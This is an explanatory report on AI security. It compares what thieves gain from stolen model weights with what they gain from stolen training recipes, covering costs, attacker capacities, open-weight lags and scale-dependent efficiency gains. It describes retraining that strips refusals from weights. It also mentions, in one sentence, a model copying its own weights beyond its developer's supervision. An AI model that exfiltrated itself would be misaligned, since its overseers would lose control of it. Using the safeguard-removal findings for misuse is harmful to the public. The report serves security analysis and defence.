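# Who gains from stolen AI model weights and who gains from stolen training recipes

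## What are weights and training recipes, and who might steal them?

A thief might want an AI developer's model weights or its training recipes. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a finished model, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A training recipe is the methods, code and know-how a developer uses to build or improve models. Thieves can take either without the other. On a common view, almost anyone who can run stolen weights can misuse them at once, while a stolen recipe mainly helps organisations that already have large computers and skilled staff. If that is right, a criminal gang has little use for a recipe, but a developer that guards only its weights is still exposed to rivals who could steal its recipe and use it.

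### From training run to weights file

A large AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. Training software sets them by running many examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Training requires data, methods and compute, which is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chip-hours.

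The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the base model more capable or better behaved, for instance through further training on selected examples or through rewards for good answers. It needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Finally, the developer builds a system around the model by adding software such as a chat interface and content filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

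Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same experts' estimate, and the resulting weights can be copied as a file. The largest such files had reached terabytes by 2024, according to RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. RAND's researchers concentrated on the weights because so much of the expense goes into producing them. Reproducing a model requires compute, data and training methods, but someone who has copied the weights needs only enough compute to run them and knowledge of the architecture, the layout of the network before training begins. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the file.

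Some developers publish this file for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called open-weight. Most of these releases leave out the training recipe. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. Someone who downloads Llama is therefore in roughly the same position as someone who steals weights, with a working model but only part of the knowledge that produced it.

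### What counts as a recipe

Other writers call training recipes "algorithmic insights" or "algorithmic secrets". The fullest treatment so far, also from RAND, is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026). It defines these insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, chips and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary. The report sorts algorithmic insights into three groups, each with well-known public examples.

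*Methods used before and during training* include network designs, ways of cleaning data and rules for dividing a compute budget. For example, the 2022 "Chinchilla" result showed that developers with a fixed amount of compute often got better results by training on more data than by making the model larger. The finding can be stated in one sentence, but it changed how companies planned very expensive training runs.

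*Post-training methods* improve a base model after the main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people preferred.

*Methods for running models* make a finished model faster, cheaper or more useful. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, quick model drafts text and the large model checks it, which can shorten the wait for an answer.

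The groups overlap slightly. For example, the RAND study describes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as both a way to cut running costs and a training method.

Recipes also vary greatly in size. Some are a trick of phrasing that a researcher could explain in a few sentences, while others are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. Size is a poor guide to value. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, is a compact idea, and participants in the RAND study thought that an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call, unlike a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the two assets are not fully separate.

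A rough measure of a recipe's worth is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 300 units of compute and a new one takes 100, the gain is three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 a year (2 to the power 12/8), which they round to three. The figure covers the progress of a whole field, so a thief who stole one method would normally get only a fraction of that gain.

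### Safeguards inside and outside the file

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, and where they are applied matters a good deal to a thief. Developers build some into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or trying to suppress particular knowledge afterwards. Other safeguards work only while the developer is running the model. The developer can filter what users type and what the model returns, check accounts, monitor for misuse, and cut users off.

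A thief who copies the weights leaves everything in that outer layer behind. The inner layer comes with the file, but further training can undo much of it, as people have shown with open-weight models. Keeping harmful knowledge out of the model from the start offers partial protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add later. A thief who steals a recipe builds their own model and decides whether it will have any safeguards at all.

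### Four types of thief

Criminals want money, and they range from lone hackers to syndicates with professional staff. Some criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Terrorist groups want to kill or intimidate for a political or religious cause. The better-funded ones may be able to mount a serious hacking operation, but training a large model is much harder.

Commercial competitors want a better or cheaper product, and they already have their own chips, data and engineers. They can also copy a model's capabilities without its weights or training recipe through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA,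 FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself put a competitor ahead of the leader.

States want military, intelligence and economic advantage, and the strongest have more resources than any other thief. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states ranked first. In practice, the types of thief overlap, since a state may steal on behalf of its companies and a criminal may sell to a state or a company.

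To compare what attackers can manage, RAND's 2024 study introduced a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which the 2026 study reuses.

| Level | Label | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
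| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
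| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The scale ranks operations rather than actors. The same state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND also warned that the levels are points on a continuum and that their labels are only illustrations, so the stated resources take precedence over the labels.

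OC3 puts criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders at the same level, although an insider may have no team or budget, only a building pass and a login. RAND grouped them because a developer must invest about as much to keep any of them out. That is sensible for a security team, but it is little help in working out who gains from a theft. A ransomware gang and a spy working for a rival laboratory might need similar effort to steal the same recipe, but only the spy has a client who could train a model with it.

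Training recipes are spread across laptops, chat messages and people's memories, so an unsophisticated thief may come across details that only a well-equipped organisation could use. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several ways of getting at recipes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and simple deception. Each of these is a single technique, though, and a complete theft will typically need several in combination.

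The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, however, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's account of the difference

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stated the common view most clearly. They argued that a stolen weights file provides "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen recipe lets the thief build models. They considered some recipes more strategically valuable than any single model because a recipe can be applied to one generation of models after another. That advantage depends, however, on having the compute, data and engineering talent to carry out the recipe.

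Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who had learned the core technique before researchers described it publicly in 2017 would have had no model to run. But every large language model the thief trained afterward would have been markedly easier to use, and the benefit would have compounded with each new generation.

They attached two qualifications that weaken this contrast. First, a thief who cannot carry out a full recipe may still sell it to someone who can, or use it to close one specific gap. Second, post-training methods and methods for running models are often cheap and fairly simple, so a small team, or even one person, might use them to strengthen a base model that anyone can download. The condition about compute, data and talent holds best for methods of training large models from scratch.

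The study draws on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, a targeted scan of the literature, and interviews with eight experts. Twenty experts took part in the workshop exercise, ten in person and ten remotely. Most worked in some form of security, while one was listed as a specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. They rated how feasible each method of attack was and how well defences would work, and the researchers used those ratings to derive security levels for developers. The researchers did not ask the experts to estimate what a given thief would gain, and they state that they did not try to measure the harm from any theft. The contrast between weights and recipes is therefore a plausible, reasoned argument by well-informed people, but it still needs testing against evidence about particular attackers.

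### Marginal value and two kinds of risk

The marginal value of a theft is what it adds to the capabilities the thief could already get from open-weight models or from paid or stolen accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has since embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is narrowing its gap with the United States. A thief gains almost nothing from stealing a better model if an open-weight one already serves their purpose, but may gain a great deal, though perhaps not for long, if they need abilities that only the leading models have.

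The gains from theft create two risks for everyone else. Catastrophic-misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause mass harm, for example by developing a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Competitive risk is the risk that a developer or a country loses its lead to a rival, with commercial and strategic consequences.

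A competitive loss hurts the developer's own business, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on strangers. A developer's commercial interest is therefore a better guide to the danger of competitive loss than to the danger of catastrophe. Not every competitive loss harms the public, either. When a method that improves AI in general spreads, the company that invented it usually loses money, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society as a whole is worse off.

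## What can a thief do with stolen weights, and what does it cost?

To use stolen weights, a thief needs suitable chips and software to run the model. The thief also has to deal with the safeguards built into the model and maintain it without its maker's support. RAND wrote in 2024 that compromising the weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". That fairly describes the thief's freedom from rules, but it leaves out these practical requirements.

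### Renting the hardware

To get answers at a useful speed, a thief has to fit all of a model's weights into the memory of the chips that run it. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 640 GB and the thief needs two servers. The newer B200 has 192 GB (Tunguz, 2026), so one eight-chip server holds about 1.5 TB, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. At $3 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $576 a day and sixteen cost $1,152.

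Three dollars an hour is close to the going rate for renting an H100. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, cites a market median of about $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists prices from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Newer chips cost more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the November 2026 median at $5.45 for a group of recent chips that includes the B200.

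| Hardware for a 1 TB model | Price per chip-hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, cheapest offer (IntuitionLabs) | $1.38 | about $530 |
| 16 H100s, market median (Narahari) | $3.39 | about $1,300 |
| 16 H100s, dearest offer (IntuitionLabs) | $12.29 | about $4,720 |
| 8 chips of the newest generation, median (Sarı) | $5.45 | about $1,050 |

A week's work at the two median prices would cost between $7,000 and $9,000, and a full year about $380,000 to $475,000. These prices can rise quickly. The price of renting a B200 more than doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour by Tunguz's figures, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush to rent GPUs that had pushed H100 prices up by 40%. In such a market, a thief might have more trouble finding available chips than paying for them.

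The least certain number in the example is the model's size, one trillion weights. The leading closed developers do not disclose how large their models are, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists even the training compute of many of them as "unknown" or "speculative" in its database. Open-weight models give some idea of the range. Tunguz lists three from July 2026 with 975 billion, 2.4 trillion and 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, would need two B200 servers, or about $2,100 a day at Sarı's median. A model with ten trillion weights would need seven, at about $7,300 a day. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of five or more, but running a single copy would still cost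 very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that go into building a leading system.

### Running and maintaining the copy

A stolen model with a conventional design would probably run on the free software available for open-weight models, after modest changes. If the design is unpublished, the thief has to write matching code or steal the developer's. A competent machine-learning engineer could do this work, which is much easier than training a model.

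The thief also goes without everything else the developer supplies with the model, such as search tools and the programs that let it carry out long tasks, and gets no corrections or newer versions. But the developer can't switch the stolen copy off. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, made the same point about published weights, and noted that adapting a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one. NTIA added that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which could make them easier to take down. A thief who rents servers faces the same risk, because the stolen file is on another company's machines.

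### One copy or thousands

A single copy can be enough to do a great deal of harm. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks on a widely used web browser without human help. The compute cost about $1,000, roughly one day's rent in the example above.

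The costs are different for someone who wants to run many agents at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated attacks on computer networks, allowing each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. A thousand agents each making one such attempt a day would cost $46,000 to $85,000 daily. At $3 per chip-hour, the same money would rent about 640 to 1,200 chips around the clock.

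This conversion is rough. An efficient operator would need fewer chips, because advertised prices include the seller's profit, while a thief without a big provider's finely tuned software might need more. But ten thousand agents would take something like ten times as many chips, and the thief would then need a large computer. The common view that anyone who can run stolen weights can misuse them holds for jobs that one copy can do, but much less for jobs that need thousands of copies at once, such as doing the work of a whole research staff.

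### How dangerous the model becomes

Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a model could lose nearly all its refusals and keep its general abilities. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives how easily these safeguards can be removed as a reason for guarding weights closely.

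Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained the model, mainly to find out how capable an attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch. A well-funded weight thief would be in much the same position. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared the results with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of that year, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers.

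In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

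To reach "High", OpenAI's internal threshold for concern, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model stayed below this threshold, and OpenAI released the weights.

A large retraining budget added little to the model's performance. Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from its use of web search. In cybersecurity, the original model had not refused. The remaining failures there were mostly general ones, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and specialised training did little to fix them. Retraining may do more for a model that has had less training to begin with. Still, the study suggests that the danger of a stolen model depends mainly on what it could do before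 the theft.

The findings call for caution, partly because OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. They acknowledged that their training data were limited and their measurements noisy. They also warned against looking only at the step from one release to the next, since many small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous one. Later evidence supports that warning. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3, the closed model the study used for comparison, scores about 147. Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download within nine months of the study, in April 2026, scores about 152.

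Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly been guidance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat this kind of worst-case testing as necessary before they publish weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that open-weight releases call for such testing, but says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. The 2025 result is therefore best read as one careful measurement of one mid-sized model, and it does not set an upper limit on what a thief could get from a much stronger one.

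### What the file reveals about the recipe

A weights file doesn't include the training code, the training data, the record of failed experiments, or the developer's plans for the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Although anyone can study those weights, people who want to know how the developers made them still depend mostly on what the developers choose to publish.

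Opinions differ on how much of the training recipe a thief could work out from stolen weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, argues that they reveal "the model architecture but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. Much of this disagreement disappears if architecture counts as part of the recipe, as it does in the RAND definition. A thief who had found the transformer architecture in a stolen file before it was published would have learned a great deal. Learning an ordinary architecture would be worth little, especially as outsiders can sometimes infer parts of a model's design from its answers and response times. The file's format also matters, because, as a reader of Banerjee's post observed, a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file that also records how the layers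 fit together.

Banerjee allows for two exceptions. A model may have absorbed the developer's methods if it keeps learning while people use it or if it was trained on the company's internal documents, and a thief could then simply ask it about them. The second possibility is realistic, since AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers. A thief who stole a model like that might also get part of the recipe, though nobody has shown publicly how much such a model could recite accurately.

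A thief can also use the stolen model as a teacher for distillation, and the developer has no account to suspend. By studying the stolen model, the thief may be able to find weaknesses in similar closed models without the monitoring that would normally catch an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes this risk for open-weight models.

### Reasons to steal weights

Banerjee's post is a useful list of motives for stealing weights, though by Banerjee's own account it took little more than an hour to write. Two of its seven entries are really reasons why a theft might disappoint: the weights contain few research secrets, and a thief would struggle to make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could respond by releasing something better.

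The remaining five are actual motives. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, weapons development or terrorism. A thief could also sell the weights to a government, perhaps for more than $100 million, although Banerjee doubts that they would be worth so much. Others might want a model before its release, and activists might publish the weights out of principle. Finally, the model itself might steal its weights by copying them to a place where its developer could not supervise it.

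A thief who openly sells or publishes stolen weights runs an extra risk of detection. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then use that phrase to test whether a suspicious service is running the model. Using the weights privately is safer, and the comparison with free models matters most for this kind of use.

### How far ahead a stolen model would be

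In late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap has been fairly stable.

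The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for some of the abilities that a dangerous thief would want. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can less easily train for.

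These lags limit what a thief gains from a model that is already on sale. Suppose the thief steals the model a month after release and needs another month to get it running. With a three-month lag, a free model of similar general ability will arrive about a month later. In hacking, where the lag is seven months, the thief's advantage lasts about five. After that, anyone can download a model comparable to the one the thief took a serious risk to steal, and perhaps run it more cheaply. They may also need less hardware, since Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

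Paid and stolen accounts further reduce the gain from stealing weights. A customer can already use most of what a released model can do, subject to the developer's filters and monitoring. A stolen copy adds the freedom to use the last few months' improvements in ability without those controls. But a free model may be unable to do the one task a thief's plan depends on, even if it scores as well as the stolen model on a general index.

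### Why unreleased models are worth more

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model was released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally good models earlier, and outsiders cannot measure how much earlier. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that leading models spend months inside the company before release, and that a rival trying to catch up would have to steal one during that period. Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model, so a thief gains all of its abilities at once and would otherwise wait longer for a free equivalent.

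Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, offers the closest example of what a thief could gain. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's independent ranking also puts GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. A thief who copied Mythos Preview in April would have had about four months in which hardly anyone outside a vetted group had similar abilities. Stealing it in September would have gained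 the thief far less, because GLM-5.3 was already available and defenders had had time to fix the vulnerabilities they found.

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical example, a model makes its developer's research five times as fast, and a thief who runs it privately gets the same boost. For similar reasons, Google DeepMind recommends especially strong security for models that could accelerate or automate AI development. To get the fivefold speedup, however, the thief would have to use the model as its developer does, running a great many copies and testing the experiments they propose on additional chips. A rented server or two can't provide enough computing power for that.

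## What does a stolen recipe give, and how much compute does it take to use?

A thief who has stolen a recipe but no weights still has to train a model. The cost depends on the model's size, how much compute the stolen methods save, and whether the thief can start from a publicly downloadable model. Training a leading model from scratch would probably cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars even with an excellent recipe, but some methods for improving an already trained model cost a few hundred dollars to apply.

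### How much a method saves

Engineers usually quote compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as three or ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of the compute budget, f(C). If training a model with an old method takes C floating-point operations (FLOP), the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). If f(C) is 10 at 10^24 FLOP, a model that used to take that much compute now takes 10^23 FLOP. At a budget of 10^20 FLOP, the same method might only halve the compute, so f(C) would be 2. A claim that a laboratory's secrets are worth a computer 10 or 100 times larger is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the compute budget.

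How long such an advantage lasts depends on how fast everyone else improves, and nobody knows that rate well. A February 2026 review from Epoch AI found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put results from 38 tests on a common scale and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. If the field's efficiency triples every year, the rate the RAND study uses, a secret method with a tenfold efficiency gain is worth about two years of progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the method is worth one year.

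### The price of a training run

This estimate assumes that a chip-hour costs $2 and that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. One chip-hour then yields 3,600 × 4×10^14, or 1.44×10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 690 million chip-hours and costs about $1.4 billion. A recipe that makes training ten times as compute-efficient cuts the cost to about $140 million.

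Two dollars is below Narahari's median price of $3.39 for an H100, but a customer who contracts for tens of thousands of chips can expect a discount. The table gives both prices. A tenfold gain moves the thief up one row.

| Size of training run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at $3.39 per chip-hour | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | 290 |
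| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $24 million | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $240 million | 29,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 290,000 |

It is hard to say which row describes a leading model today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but that data on individual models have been scarce since 2024. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, repeats a figure of 10^26 for present runs from AI 2040, a policy proposal. At the historical growth rate, developers would reach 10^27 in about another year and a half. They can afford to do so. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds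 for 2026.

Money is only part of the difficulty. Nobody can discreetly assemble 29,000 chips in one place through credit card fraud, and keeping that many working together takes specialist skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. The thief also needs training data.

### The experiments a thief can skip

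Compute-equivalent gain understates the value of a complete recipe because it measures only the saving on one training run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the final run, a developer pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer with a final run costing $1.4 billion would spend about $12.5 billion on other research compute. A thief with full records of what worked and what failed could skip much of this spending, even if the methods themselves were not unusually efficient.

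Developing a recipe can cost far more than using it, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Someone with DeepSeek's complete recipe, a comparable dataset and a rented cluster might have trained a similar model for closer to $5.6 million.

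A thief would usually have to test stolen methods further, because they were tuned for another company's chips and data. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can learn a good deal from their rivals' releases, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. It also doubts that learning a rival's methods can make up for having a tenth of its compute. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader made further progress. These points concern ordinary imitation. Stolen laboratory records would save more work than a published model does, but they would not shorten the final run by much unless the methods in them were also more efficient.

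### Why large computers gain more

Gundlach and colleagues studied where past efficiency gains came from. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language model pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain came from hundreds of small improvements, each equally useful at any scale, a thief with a modest computer could hope to benefit from most of them.

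The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component and measure the effect. Using a small Transformer, they varied the activation function (the rule by which each unit responds to its inputs), the way the network represents word order, the normalisation of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, to a modern Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this size, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The improvements overlap, so a thief who multiplies the individual gains of several stolen tricks will overestimate their combined benefit.

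Published estimates for three things the team did not test raised the total somewhat: mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each token (a factor of 2), better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.7), and better data (up to 3). Even so, the total was less than 100 at small scale, far short of 22,000.

The researchers found most of the missing factor by training Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and tracking how loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, changed as compute increased. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By contrast, a modern Transformer and a version without four later improvements got better with scale at almost the same rate.

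The second change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule. It replaced a 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues that put too much of any added compute into model size. Using known equations, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the switch improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 and roughly 18 at 10^24. A developer with a small computer would therefore have gained very little from stealing the idea before publication, while one with a large computer could have saved most of its training compute. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

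Extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms and found that the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the gain.

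The reason a gain can grow with the budget takes only a few lines of algebra. Start with the loss and subtract the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Suppose that what remains falls as aC^(−α) under the old method and as bC^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old:

b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

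f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

When the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger, the gain grows with C as long as both curves hold.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so f grows roughly as C^0.28, and each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easier one, so the gain should rise by a factor of 100^0.28, or about 3.6. This is close to the observed rise from 7.9 to 29. The stripped-down Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its handicap grows by only about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute.

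Suppose two thieves steal the same method, and its gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's does. One wants a model that would take 10^27 FLOP to train without the method. The gain at that scale is 10, so this thief saves nine-tenths of the bill, about $1.25 billion at $2 per chip-hour. The other wants a model that would take 10^24 FLOP, where the gain is only about 1.4. That saves 30 per cent, or some $400,000.

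A thief with only a small computer will also find it harder to tell which stolen ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method may look unimpressive in a small test and prove transformative later. According to Epoch AI's review, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. For a well-equipped thief, a list of the ideas that survived the large tests could be the most useful part of the recipe.

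### Doubts about the evidence

The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, against trillions in the biggest open-weight models, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of an older type. Epoch AI's reviewer objected that the conclusions depend on extrapolating the curves across five orders of magnitude of compute, over which the relationship between scale and efficiency might change. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction and held the measured loss fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in those tests, so that finding is more reliable than the total of 3,360.

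The study also covers only pre-training methods from before 2024, and it includes no experiments on data. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would help explain why models improved so much in 2025 without much growth in training compute. The methods for cleaning or generating data are part of the recipe, but someone who steals them still has to produce the dataset. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps when compute is scarce and does harm when it is plentiful, so some of these methods may even work best for a thief with little compute.

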